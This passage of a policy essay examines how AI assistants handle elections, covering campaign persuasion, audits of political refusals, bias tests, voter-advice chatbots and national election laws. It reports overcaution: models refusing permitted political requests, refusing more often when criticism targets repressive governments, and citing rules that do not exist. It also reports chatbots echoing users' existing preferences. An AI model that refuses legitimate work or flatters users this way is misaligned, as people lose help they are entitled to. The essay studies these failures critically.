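**Exploiting a known vulnerability** is the most serious case. Suppose a campaign sends accurate crime reports at midnight to a voter who is terrified of burglary. If the campaign told her that it chose her because she scares easily, and chose midnight because she would be tired, the messages would lose their effect. A daytime leaflet about policing, sent to a voter who told a canvasser that she worries about burglary, would still work if the campaign explained why she received it. Both campaigns use the same fact about the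 voter, so a rule based only on whether a message uses personal data would treat them the same.

The strategies in the petition study help show where honest persuasion ends. One asked people to plan when and how they would act, which helps them do something they have already decided to do. Another moved from small commitments to larger ones, which is more doubtful because it may depend on people not noticing where the requests are heading. The planning strategy raised signing by 21.2 points, the escalating one by 20.6, plain information about the issue by 16.2, and a mixture of all the strategies by 23.7. A campaign that gave up the doubtful methods would lose some of the effect but keep most of it.

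The prompt often contains the evidence a developer needs to identify manipulation, because a user who wants a manipulative message may have to tell the model what the recipient's weakness is and how to use it. A spreadsheet column labelled "recently bereaved" is a good reason to stop and ask. Anthropic's rule on products and services that use manipulative techniques would be easier to apply if it gave examples like these.

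### Whether to limit volume

OpenAI's strongest argument for its ban is that the emails weaken shared debate, regardless of how many votes they win. When a candidate makes a speech, opponents and reporters hear the same words as the voters. If she sends 5,000 different emails, nobody outside the campaign sees them all. She could promise bus passengers that fares come first and promise drivers that parking comes first, and no single reader would notice the conflict. Each email might be accurate about what she intends to do for that reader.

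AI lets campaigns send many more versions of a message than they could by printed mail, which is often cited as a precedent. Campaigns have long sent pensioners one leaflet and parents another, choosing the recipients from lists of registered voters. But printing costs kept the number of versions low, so a determined reporter could collect most of them. With AI, a reporter may no longer be able to do that, even if each email resembles an ordinary leaflet.

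OpenAI's other argument, that society needs time to adapt, is weaker for tailored emails now that experiments suggest personal data helps only modestly and very few people are willing to listen. Waiting makes more sense for conversations with AI, because the two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness after what seems to have been routine retraining. Persuasiveness can evidently rise sharply without anyone intending it, so each new model needs its own test.

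A ban on volume also affects campaigns unequally. A Senate candidate can hire twenty people to write to different groups of voters, but a school board candidate with two volunteers can't. An AI model might let her come closer to matching a richer rival. But if reaching people is the main difficulty, the campaign that can afford more advertising and better lists keeps its advantage whoever writes the messages.

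A campaign that OpenAI turns away can also download a model, and even a small one can become persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues took the downloadable Llama 3.1 8B and had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies at each turn. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A well-funded campaign could copy this method, but the school board candidate probably couldn't.

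Several rules short of a ban would deal with particular problems:

- *Disclosure.* Chen and colleagues' chatbot was as persuasive when it said it was an AI as when it claimed to be human. A label therefore costs an honest campaign almost nothing. It won't protect voters by weakening the message, but it does tell them that nobody sat down to write to them personally.
- *Human sign-off.* At 30 seconds each, reading 5,000 emails takes about 42 hours, and few people would still be paying attention by the end. A campaign could instead approve 40 paragraphs and let the model choose among them for each voter. Someone would then have checked every claim.
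- *Limits on personal data.* A campaign could use a voter's address, party registration and anything she has told it about her concerns, but not her health, her debts or a guess about her state of mind. A developer can enforce this more easily than many election rules, because the data has to reach the model before it can shape the text.
- *A public copy.* The campaign would post every version of its message on a page that anyone can search, with the voters' details removed. Reporters could then find the promises to drivers and the promises to bus passengers.

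Together these measures answer most of the objections to the 5,000 emails, and a developer that adopted them could reasonably let the campaign send the emails. The public copy matters most because it addresses the one objection that applies even when every email is true and exploits no one's weakness. It is also the hardest measure for a developer to check, since the final emails may never pass through the model.

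A campaign chatbot deserves more caution. Nobody can approve its replies in advance, it can make dozens of claims before anyone checks one, and in the experiments, conversation was considerably more persuasive than a written message. OpenAI's ban is easier to defend for chatbots than for email. A developer that wants to allow them could begin with chatbots that answer only from material the campaign has approved, identify themselves as the campaign's AI, and keep records that an outsider can check for errors.

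## What is lost when an assistant refuses political requests

A campaign that can't produce its 5,000 emails with ChatGPT can get them written another way. Most people who get a refusal on a political subject have fewer alternatives, and few of them were trying to reach thousands of voters. *Over-refusal* means declining or evasively answering a request that the usage policy permits or should permit. It is easier to overlook than a fake election notice, which may make the news, because a voter who gets no answer just closes the window.

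### Who bears the cost

Voters need the most help with contests that hardly anyone covers. Rikki Powers, a Democrat in Baltimore, spent about 20 hours researching his previous ballot and, with Claude, one hour on his 2026 primary ballot, according to *‘Who should I vote for?’*, a New York Times story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Few people would spend 20 hours on a ballot. Without an assistant, many would vote by party label or familiar name, or leave those races blank.

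When an assistant refuses political requests, a school board candidate with two volunteers writes her own leaflet after work. A tenant who speaks Vietnamese at home and wants to write to a councillor about rents can still use a translation program, but it won't help her work out which of her points a councillor can act on, so she may ask her teenage son to write the letter, or give up.

If an assistant refuses to write two op-eds for a teacher's class, one on each side of a ballot measure, she can write both herself, but the one she disagrees with will probably be weaker, which spoils the lesson. A reporter on a small paper who can't get help comparing a candidate's claims with six years of council minutes may print only the claims and the opponent's denial.

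Researchers who study disinformation sometimes need hundreds of realistic false posts to test a filter. If an assistant refuses to write them, the researchers can collect old posts, which the filter's designers may already have used, or generate new ones with a downloaded model that refuses less. Their results may not apply to text from the commercial model they wanted to study.

### How often models refuse

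The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, published the first large comparison, *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, in February 2024. Its researchers asked chatbots for text that was lawful but likely to hurt members of a group, such as the main arguments for a contested claim about transgender women. Most of the chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts.

For a larger audit, The Future of Free Speech (2025) sent 64 prompts to each of eight models in August and September 2025. Twenty-four prompts asked for the arguments behind a position, and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one. The prompts covered opposing positions, for example that Marine Le Pen's ban from the French presidential election threatens democracy and that it doesn't. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined or argued against the requested position, but not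 if it made the requested case and added counterarguments.

| Model | Arguments accepted | Facebook posts accepted | All prompts accepted | Same company's model, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not compared |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not compared |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not compared |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
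| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | Not compared |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | Not compared |

Only the two Chinese models refused to give arguments, always on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen massacre. The American models refused only to write Facebook posts. This is odd, because a user who has the arguments can turn them into a post in a few minutes.

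Anthropic's policy explains some of Claude's low score. Its ban on advocating any political issue or position stayed in force until September 15, five days after the test ended. Read literally, the ban covered nearly all of the 40 posts, yet Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 23 of them. It may have refused the other 17 because it was following a rule that was too broad, which retraining the model alone wouldn't fix. In February 2024, Anthropic's model wrote none of the posts in the smaller set.

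The researchers ran each prompt once, in English, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between Llama and Gemini, for example, is only three answers. The researchers also chose the topics themselves, by consensus. On its page about the report, The Future of Free Speech describes outright refusal as rare by 2025 and mentions modest evidence of models arguing against the request instead. "Rare" understates how often Claude Sonnet 4 refused, although some of its 17 refusals may have been arguments against the request.

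Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the think tank has since begun working with it and two other organisations on a broader review of how models handle free expression. This work gives the think tank a chance to influence the models it ranks, but readers of its next ranking should know about the connection.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tests whether refusals depend on whom the user wants to criticise. In March 2026 the Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, collected 13,524 responses from ten models made by six companies, using seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 14% of requests for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick when the target was in Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK or the US. They refused 34% when it was in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey, where governments actively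 punish some political criticism.

Every request came from Australia, so none of those governments' laws applied to the person asking. But Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's ban on insulting the king. Some refusals cited a supposed general rule against criticising named world leaders, but those models wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles.

The Board couldn't determine what caused the difference. Biased training data or deliberate restrictions could produce it. Concern for the user's safety may also contribute, since someone can go to prison for carrying a flyer against the Saudi crown prince, but a model can write the flyer and mention the danger. Ordinary products might well refuse more often than the tested models, because the researchers told the models to follow instructions exactly and switched off the cloud providers' extra filters.

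The Board wants developers to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer. A developer can do this for a filter, which can record the rule it applied. It is much harder when a refusal comes from training, because the model may give a reason unrelated to the real cause.

People who write in languages other than English may also get different answers. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* describes separate research by American academics, who questioned US-built models in several languages. They found that governments can influence a model's answers by influencing the non-English text that developers train it on. If the tenant asks about politics in Vietnamese to avoid misunderstandings, she may get a different answer than she would in English.

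Developers have replaced most of the models in both audits, so the percentages don't describe the assistants people use now. The patterns are more useful because they suggest testing requests for text the user could publish and for criticism of governments that punish critics.

### When one side gets more refusals

A refusal rate doesn't show whose requests the model refused. A model that refuses 10% of political requests may refuse 10% from each side, or 18% from one and 2% from the other. In its 2024 audit, The Future of Free Speech found chatbots that would argue one side of a question but not the other, though it called this evidence anecdotal.

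Developers look for such differences with mirrored prompts. A tester asks for an op-ed in favour of a higher minimum wage, asks separately for one against it, and compares the answers. Anthropic published a set of 1,350 such pairs in November 2025, covering 150 topics, and uses another model to grade the results. A model loses points if it writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a single sentence for the other. In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The scores don't show which side did worse in the remaining 4% or 5%. If it was nearly always the same side, a small average difference could still be a consistent bias.

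OpenAI's test for political bias, described in October 2025, has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic appears in five versions, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checks answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and declining without good reason. By this measure, GPT-5 was about 30% less biased than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI mentions the test in its 2026 election post but doesn't give a newer score.

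OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, including recipes and computer code, showed signs of political bias. If politics made up 0.5% of ChatGPT's traffic, as it did for Claude in the spring of 2026, up to 2% of its political responses could be biased.

Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, questions why both companies count refusals as a sign of bias. He has a point, because a model that refuses everyone equally favours nobody. But such a model could get a perfect score for even-handedness while being useless, so a developer has to measure refusals somewhere. The clearest approach is to report both the overall refusal rate and the difference in refusal rates between political sides.

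Mirrored prompts are also limited because some political claims don't have an equally accurate opposite. Fraud did not decide the 2020 presidential election, so a request to argue that it did is not equivalent to a request to argue that it didn't. A developer that trained a model to treat the two requests identically would raise the model's score by making it less accurate. The method works best on questions of value, such as how high the minimum wage should be.

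The US government has also put pressure on AI companies. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. It named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that shouldn't shape a model's answers. The order covers only federal purchases, but it gives developers that want federal contracts a reason to apply the same standards to their public models. Bernard adds that conservatives' accusations of bias make any election measure fraught for AI companies. This pressure may have usefully encouraged companies to measure uneven refusals, but it also gives them a reason to accept the current administration's idea of neutrality, which the next administration may not share.

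### Google's blanket refusal

Refusing every election question is one way to avoid favouring a side. Google announced in December 2023 that it would limit the election questions its chatbot answered, and by March 2024 it was applying the limits in countries with elections that year, including the US and India. The chatbot, by then called Gemini, told people to try Google Search instead. The limits also blocked simple factual questions about politicians. In March 2025, months after the US presidential election, TechCrunch found that Gemini sometimes declined to name the sitting president.

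By June 2026 Google had lifted most of these limits. Bernard reports that Gemini and AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of Google Search, now respond to election questions. When he tried an ordinary Google search, the results still did not include AI-written answers.

Sending people to a search engine works reasonably well for someone who wants to know when the polls close, because the election office's page is usually near the top of the results. It doesn't help much with comparing four candidates for a water board, because the voter gets a list of links and still has to do the comparison. The main argument for the block was therefore that Gemini's own answers might be wrong.

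### The cost of a wrong answer

Inaccurate answers to voters' questions were a serious concern in early 2024. When Proof News, a nonprofit newsroom, and its partners had election officials and other experts rate five models' answers to such questions, the experts judged about half of the answers inaccurate. An assistant that gives the wrong polling date, even with no intent to deceive, can cause a voter to miss the election just as a fake text message with the wrong date can.

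Later tests had much better results. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, published in August 2026, tested ChatGPT and Google AI on common questions about registration, polling places, election dates, voting by mail, candidates and vote counting. In a preliminary round, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained errors. The main round, which finished in early 2026, found no verifiable factual errors from either.

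Many of the accurate answers were incomplete, and neither product consistently directed voters to their state's official election website. An omission can be as harmful as an error. For example, if an assistant gives the correct deadline for returning a mail ballot but doesn't say that the ballot must arrive by then, not just be postmarked, the voter may mail it too late.

The zero doesn't mean that chatbots no longer get voting rules wrong. The day before the midterms, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Both reports can be right, because States United tested two products on routine questions months before the election, and both the products and the rules changed before November. People also ask about unusual situations, such as whether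 they can vote after moving to another county last week.

Google's refusal protected voters when half of the answers were wrong. An error rate of 7% or 8% is still too high when a wrong answer can make someone lose their vote, but it supports a narrower response, such as showing the official page next to every answer on voting rules. Once errors on common questions are close to zero, a blanket refusal probably does more harm than good, because people who get no answer may rely on a neighbour or a social media post, and nobody has measured how often those are wrong.

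### Searching, linking and admitting uncertainty

An assistant can look up the answer, cite the source and say what it couldn't confirm, instead of refusing or guessing. If a voter asks whether they can still register, the assistant needs their state, and sometimes their county. It should then check the election office's current page, link to it, give the deadline for each way of registering, and mention anything that depends on facts it doesn't have, such as whether the voter has an accepted ID.

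Companies have built parts of this into their products. During the midterms, OpenAI used data on deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with state and local election officials. ChatGPT's answers also included official links and, after the polls closed, vote counts from the Associated Press. Anthropic showed a banner next to Claude's answers that linked to TurboVote, Democracy Works' service for voters. Voters who click the banner can get help even if Claude's answer is wrong.

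A model also has to search when a question requires it. Anthropic tested this with more than 600 questions about the midterms, based on about 200 prompts, each worded three ways. Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. Some of the remaining questions may not have needed a search, but a model that answers questions about candidates from memory can easily miss someone who entered the race after its training ended. Searching can also lead to a wrong answer, because the model may find an old page or one of the fake local news sites that campaigns plant for AI systems to read. For voting rules, the developer can avoid most of that risk by having the model rely only on election offices and organisations that work with them.

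These features mostly exist in the companies' own apps. A customer who builds a voter-information service on Claude or GPT has to add search and links. If the model has neither, it should say that its information may be out of date and tell the voter to contact the local election office, rather than confidently state a date.

Stating uncertainty is just as useful for questions about candidates. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia voter who compared two Senate candidates on immigration. ChatGPT found a detailed record for the incumbent, Shelley Moore Capito, but little from her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson. It told him that, for this reason, it had not assumed she held the usual Democratic positions. A guess would probably have been right on most points, but he would have had no way to tell which ones.

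### Voters who ask whom to choose

Anthropic found that voters are most likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures. Many judicial elections don't list parties on the ballot, and newspapers rarely cover them.

Refusing is the simplest response to a political request, but users can get around it by rephrasing, so it mainly affects people who don't know they can. Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles Democrat in the New York Times story, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined, but when she asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, it gave her a detailed guide and recommended a candidate for mayor. ChatGPT likewise resisted when a Georgia voter asked which candidate was the most libertarian, but suggested one after he told it to use the candidates' voting records.

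**Matching** means comparing candidates' positions with the voter's stated priorities. ChatGPT offered this to the West Virginia voter, though it had earlier refused to discuss politics with him. The best evidence for the approach comes from Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, which describes an AI voter guide built on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia. In a 2024 experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, people who used the guide chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences than people who used whatever source they liked. Guide users also reported less hostility towards the other party and a stronger intention to vote. The experiment can't separate the benefit of the AI from that of Ballotpedia's data, and an ordinary chatbot that searches the open web may not do as well.

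An experiment during Japan's general election in February 2026 suggests that a model's voting advice depends heavily on the information it can reach. Researchers gave five models from three companies profiles of voters and asked which party each voter should support. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views. Stanford APARC, the university's Asia-Pacific research centre, reports that the researchers traced this to the information AI systems could access. Some of those voters may have been closest to the Communists, but a party can also do well in such a comparison because its material is easy to find, and the voter can't tell which reason explains the recommendation.

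American campaigns have noticed the same opportunity and, according to the Times story, now publish more material online in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. The political scientist Yamil Velez expects chatbots to favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. He also points out that most voters would never spend hours at the county clerk's office, so it makes little sense to compare a chatbot with perfect research.

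Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. Rafael Batista, a Johns Hopkins researcher, told NPR that a chatbot may select facts that reinforce a voter's existing preference, so the voter leaves "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". A developer can reduce this by having the model include the best reason to prefer the runner-up, even if the user didn't ask.

**Recommending** a candidate goes further, and it matters whose values the recommendation reflects. Bernard cites a report that xAI's chatbot readily endorses candidates. An endorsement based on a model's own preferences resembles a newspaper's, except that the model can repeat it privately to millions of people who may think it is neutral advice. The persuasion experiments give good reason to avoid such endorsements, since a short conversation can move opinion by several points.

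Advice based on the voter's own values is much easier to defend. In Astral Codex Ten's *Use AI This Election*, a California blogger tells Claude that his politics are centrist and liberal, names three writers he likes, and asks for each candidate's policies and endorsements, the main differences and some advice. If the model compares the candidates but won't say which one best fits the values he described, its refusal only makes him do the last step himself.

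The assistant should still explain the reasoning behind its conclusion so that voters can check its assumptions. Taylor wanted to keep the Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the top two places in the mayoral primary. Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the councilwoman Nithya Raman. If Bass was already safe, this was the wrong choice, because Raman was competing with Pratt for second place and only a vote for her could have helped keep him out. Pratt lost anyway, but if Claude had stated what it assumed about Bass's lead, Taylor could have checked it against a poll.

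A sensible default is for the assistant to ask what the voter cares about, compare the candidates on those points with sources, and say which one seems closest if the voter wants to know. If the voter won't give any criteria, the assistant can offer a neutral summary, but it shouldn't choose for them. (Brazil has its own rules on chatbots in elections, so this default can't apply everywhere.)

Matching works well for ballot measures. The assistant can explain what a yes or no vote would change, what the measure would cost and who is paying for the campaigns, and relate this to what the voter wants. Judicial races are harder because ethics rules generally stop candidates from promising how they will rule, which leaves few positions to match. The assistant can report the candidates' experience, endorsements, and any local bar association ratings or discipline. If it finds nothing useful about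 either candidate, it should say so, and it can add that leaving one race blank doesn't invalidate the rest of the ballot.

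## Where national laws differ and how a global policy copes

In Los Angeles, an assistant can compare the candidates on a voter's ballot and tell her which one seems closest to her views. Brazil's electoral court barred AI companies from offering this help in the country's 2026 election, even to voters who asked. Few countries regulate chatbots' election answers so directly, but many democracies punish political speech that American courts protect. A developer that offers one assistant in all these countries has to decide whose rules to follow.

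### False statements about candidates

Britain punishes some false claims about candidates even if the speaker believed them. Section 106 of the *Representation of the People Act 1983* covers false statements of fact about a candidate's "personal character or conduct", made before or during an election to affect the result. Speakers have a defence only if they can show that they believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to. In an American defamation suit, by contrast, the politician has to prove actual malice. A volunteer who repeats a rumour without checking it may therefore commit an offence in Britain but not be liable for defamation in the United States.

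Phil Woolas, a Labour MP, lost his seat under this law. In 2010 he won Oldham East and Saddleworth by 103 votes. He had claimed in leaflets that his Liberal Democrat opponent, Elwyn Watkins, sought the support of Muslims who advocated violence, refused to condemn extremists who threatened Woolas, and broke a promise to live in the constituency. An election court found that all three claims were false and broke section 106.

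Woolas asked for a review, and in *R (on the application of Woolas) v The Parliamentary Election Court* (2010) the High Court upheld the finding on the two claims about extremists but overturned the one about where Watkins lived, because that claim concerned Watkins's political position. The two remaining claims were enough to void the election and bar Woolas from the House of Commons for three years.

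British law distinguishes personal claims from political ones largely regardless of how serious the lie is. The judges reviewed a case from the Boer War in which an MP's opponents said he had done nothing but take the enemy's side. That claim counted as political, so it was lawful even if false. But a judge in another old case thought it would be an offence to say falsely that a temperance campaigner had drunk a glass of sherry. Under this test, Marilou Rickert's false claim about how a senator voted would be lawful in Britain too.

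The British and American judges disagree more deeply about deliberate lies. The High Court held that freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights "does not extend to a right to be dishonest and tell lies", whether the lie is personal or political. In *Alvarez*, Justice Kennedy refused to recognise any such general exception. Parliament could therefore probably extend section 106 to lies about voting records, while an American legislature that tried would face strict scrutiny.

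British courts rarely unseat anyone this way. The High Court counted only seven successful petitions in parliamentary elections since 1918. Courts can also impose smaller penalties. Press Gazette's *The law, the election and thumping voters* (2001) describes a journalist who was fined £250 in 1998 for falsely writing online that a candidate was gay.

Canadian law lists the kinds of false election claims it punishes. According to Law Times' *Court hears constitutional challenge to election law prohibiting certain false statements*, section 91 of the Canada Elections Act covers false claims that a candidate or a public figure associated with a party has broken the law or is under investigation, and false claims about matters such as citizenship. Gee (2021), in *Can the Government Prohibit the Spread of Falsehoods in an Election?*, gives the example of a Conservative official who falsely tweeted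 in 2019 that the police were investigating Justin Trudeau.

Parliament removed the word "knowingly" from the section in 2019, so an honest mistake could lead to a $50,000 fine or five years in prison. An Ontario judge struck down the main provision in February 2021 as an unjustified limit on free expression (Law Times, *Superior Court rules federal election misinformation law unconstitutional*, 2021). Parliament restored the knowledge requirement that June. The amended law still punishes more lies than American law does, because prosecutors don't have to show that the lie damaged anyone's reputation. But it would not apply to a volunteer who copied a false accusation from a newspaper in good faith.

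South Australia has one of the broadest laws against misleading election advertising in any democracy. Section 113 of its Electoral Act 1985 makes it an offence to authorise an election advertisement containing a purported statement of fact that is "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent". The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the advertiser knew the statement was misleading. In *Cameron v Becker* (1995), a Labor official had authorised a television advertisement saying that a Liberal government would close any school with fewer than 300 students. The state's Supreme Court rejected the argument that the law violated the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution.

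South Australia's statute is narrower than Anthropic's ban on "false or misleading information" about candidates and policies. It prohibits a statement only if it is both inaccurate and misleading, so the true but misleading headline "Police question candidate over murder" would probably be legal there, but Anthropic's clause would cover it. The statute also applies only to advertisements, whereas Anthropic's clause covers private drafts too. The state can refer disputes to an electoral commissioner, who asks for a correction.

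Australian federal law is far more permissive. It prohibited untrue statements likely to mislead voters in relation to casting their vote, but in *Evans v Crichton-Browne* (1981) the High Court of Australia unanimously held that this covered only how people record their vote, not how they decide whom to support. Parliament enacted a broader ban in 1983 and repealed it a year later. A text message with the wrong election date is therefore unlawful throughout the country, while a false advertisement about school closures can be an offence in a South Australian state election but legal there in a federal one.

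### Court orders during a campaign

American courts rarely stop political speech before a full trial. France created a faster procedure in 2018 for the three months before the month of a national election. A judge has 48 hours to decide whether to order a website or platform to stop the spread of false factual claims that could distort the vote. The Constitutional Council limited the law to manifestly false claims and excluded opinion, parody and simple exaggeration. The claims must also have been spread deliberately, on a massive scale, and through artificial or automated means such as bots or paid promotion.

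The first case brought under the statute shows how narrow it is. In May 2019 the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, tweeted that protesters had attacked a Paris hospital. They had in fact entered its grounds, apparently to escape tear gas. Two opposition politicians asked a court to have the tweet removed. The judge refused because Castaner had exaggerated a real event, and nobody had shown that bots or payments had spread the tweet. The statute also led Twitter to briefly refuse the French government's own advertisements encouraging people to register to vote, because the company was unsure how to meet the law's transparency rules.

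Brazilian courts go further. The day before the 2026 presidential runoff, Morales (2026) reported in *Brazil Court Bars False Posts Before Vote* that the electoral court had barred the politicians Nikolas Ferreira and Pablo Marçal from publishing false posts until the vote, with a fine of about US$20,000 per post. Such an order covers posts not yet written. A developer whose product either politician uses still has to judge each draft, and its ordinary rule against fabrication is enough for that.

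### Synthetic media

In the United States, judges have blocked some election deepfake laws because the laws required parodists to add labels. Since January 2024, South Korea's Public Official Election Act has banned making or distributing AI-generated campaign material that is hard to tell from reality in the 90 days before an election, even if it is labelled. Violators face up to seven years in prison. Before the 90-day period, such material is allowed if it is labelled. The ban applies whether or not the material deceives anyone, so it covers a candidate's own avatar. Yoon Suk Yeol's campaign used a popular "AI Yoon" avatar in the 2022 presidential election, and today it would have to take the avatar down for the final 90 days.

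Singapore's 2024 law is more precise. From the day the government calls an election until the polls close, it prohibits online election advertising that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they didn't. The ban includes flattering fakes, so it avoids one of the faults Judge Mendez found in California's law, which punished only fakes that hurt a candidate. Singapore's test is close to whether a stranger would take the file for a genuine record, so a developer that already refuses realistic fakes of candidates would have little to change there.

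India relies mainly on labels. Rules in force since February 20, 2026 require platforms to label realistic AI-generated media and attach identifying metadata. Platforms must also remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order. In October 2025, India's Election Commission told parties to label AI campaign images, with the label covering at least 10% of the visible area.

Brazil combines these approaches. *Resolução nº 23.755*, issued by the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), amended Brazil's election advertising rules in March 2026. Campaigns have to disclose that AI made or altered their material and name the technology. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish new synthetic content that uses the image or voice of a candidate or public figure, even with a label. If a claimant can't reasonably prove that a file is fake, a judge can require the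 person responsible for it to explain how they used AI and show that the information is true.

Brazil has banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate since 2024, even when the person shown consents. Candidates who use them risk losing their registration, according to ORF America's *Brazil’s Ambitious AI Electoral Framework Confronts a Test*. The definition of a deepfake was evidently still unsettled. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes* that the court moved to expand its rules after an AI avatar of former president Jair Bolsonaro campaigned despite a ban on his communications.

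The TSE also treats a missing label as a violation in its own right. In an order about realistic synthetic images of public figures, it reasoned that leaving out the label turned a dispute about protected criticism into one about compulsory transparency. In Brazil, a satirist like Christopher Kohls would get little help from arguing that a label ruins the joke.

The resolution is also stricter than American law on claims of fraud. Internet companies must remove information that discredits the electronic voting system if it is false or lacks technical proof, without waiting for a court order. They must give the user an explanation and a chance to appeal. A Brazilian therefore needs technical evidence before posting that the machines changed the result, while an American columnist can publish an opinion that the last election was "stolen".

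### Brazil's rule on chatbots

The resolution's most unusual clause applies to companies that offer AI systems. They may not "rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise" (in translation) candidates or parties, even when a user asks. They also may not give opinions, indicate a preference or favour anyone, directly or indirectly. A separate clause prohibits making sexual images of candidates.

There is a reasonable case for the ban, given how much a conversation can shift opinion and how the models in the Japanese experiment steered left-leaning voters towards one party. But the ban also appears to forbid matching candidates to a voter's priorities. That would be more useful in Brazil than almost anywhere, because voters there choose members of Congress from long lists, with more than a thousand candidates in the largest state.

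Nobody has settled what "rank" means. *Boca de IA* (2026), an audit by the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, tested seven chatbots with the same questions in March 2026, before the rule took effect, and again in May. Because no court had interpreted the clause, the researchers counted any ranking, whatever criterion the chatbot used.

| Chatbot | Answers with ranking, March | Answers with ranking, May |
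|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| All seven | 66% | 78% |

The rise in the average after the ban is only weak evidence that companies ignored it. The May percentages are consistent with 11 answers per chatbot, so a single answer would change a score by nine points. Meta's assistant scored zero in March because it blocked all election questions, and Meta replaced its model in April. The average of the other six chatbots fell only slightly, from about 77% to 74%.

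The broad definition matters more, because a chatbot that lists candidates in order of their poll numbers can count as ranking them. *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) describes a survey by the FGV, a Brazilian university, in which President Lula appeared before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that named both. One of the questions only asked who was running for president. The article says the order isn't a sign of political preference. Any list has to put someone first, so under the broadest reading a chatbot can comply only by not naming the candidates.

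Officials seem to read the rule more narrowly. On September 2, the TSE's disinformation unit told prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when asked to recommend candidates, according to The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026). The newsletter contrasts this with a study in which chatbots did choose a candidate when given the right prompt. Lopes (2026), in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*, also reported that the campaign group Ekō had found chatbots suggesting candidates.

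The penalty is also unclear because the rule sets no specific sanctions. An election lawyer told AFP for *Chatbots at the ballot box* that the court could impose a daily fine, but companies could challenge the amount. The TSE has other ways to apply pressure. Its *Portaria nº 463, de 27 de julho de 2026* (2026) required internet companies, including those that offer generative AI, to file compliance plans.

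OpenAI filed its *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) on August 16. The plan covers ChatGPT, including its web search, image generation and custom versions that users build. OpenAI argues that it can't ensure compliance for content that outside apps display inside ChatGPT. The plan's main scope also excludes OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products on its models. That is a substantial gap for voters, because a Brazilian start-up could build a voting adviser on the same model. The clause applies to anyone who offers an AI system, so the start-up would be responsible for obeying it.

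A developer can comply without refusing every question about candidates. In Brazil, its assistant could list candidates in random order, say that the order is random, and give their positions on the issues the voter asks about, with links to their official programmes. It could not tell the voter which candidate fits best.

### The European Union's rules on targeting and AI

The EU regulates how campaigns reach voters more than what they say. Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has applied in full since October 10, 2025. It requires political advertisements to carry a label and a notice naming the sponsor, and it provides for a public European repository of online political advertisements. The repository resembles the public copy suggested for the 5,000 emails.

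The rules on personal data would stop most versions of those emails. A campaign can target online political advertising only with data it collected from the voter, and only if she explicitly agreed to that use. It can't profile people using sensitive data, which in EU law includes political opinions, so it couldn't use a list sorted by party even with her consent. Parties may still write to their own members and newsletter subscribers. Anthropic's removal of its targeting clause therefore made little difference to a campaign in France or Poland, which still needs the voter's permission. OpenAI's ban is stricter than EU law in one respect, because it also covers emails to voters who agreed.

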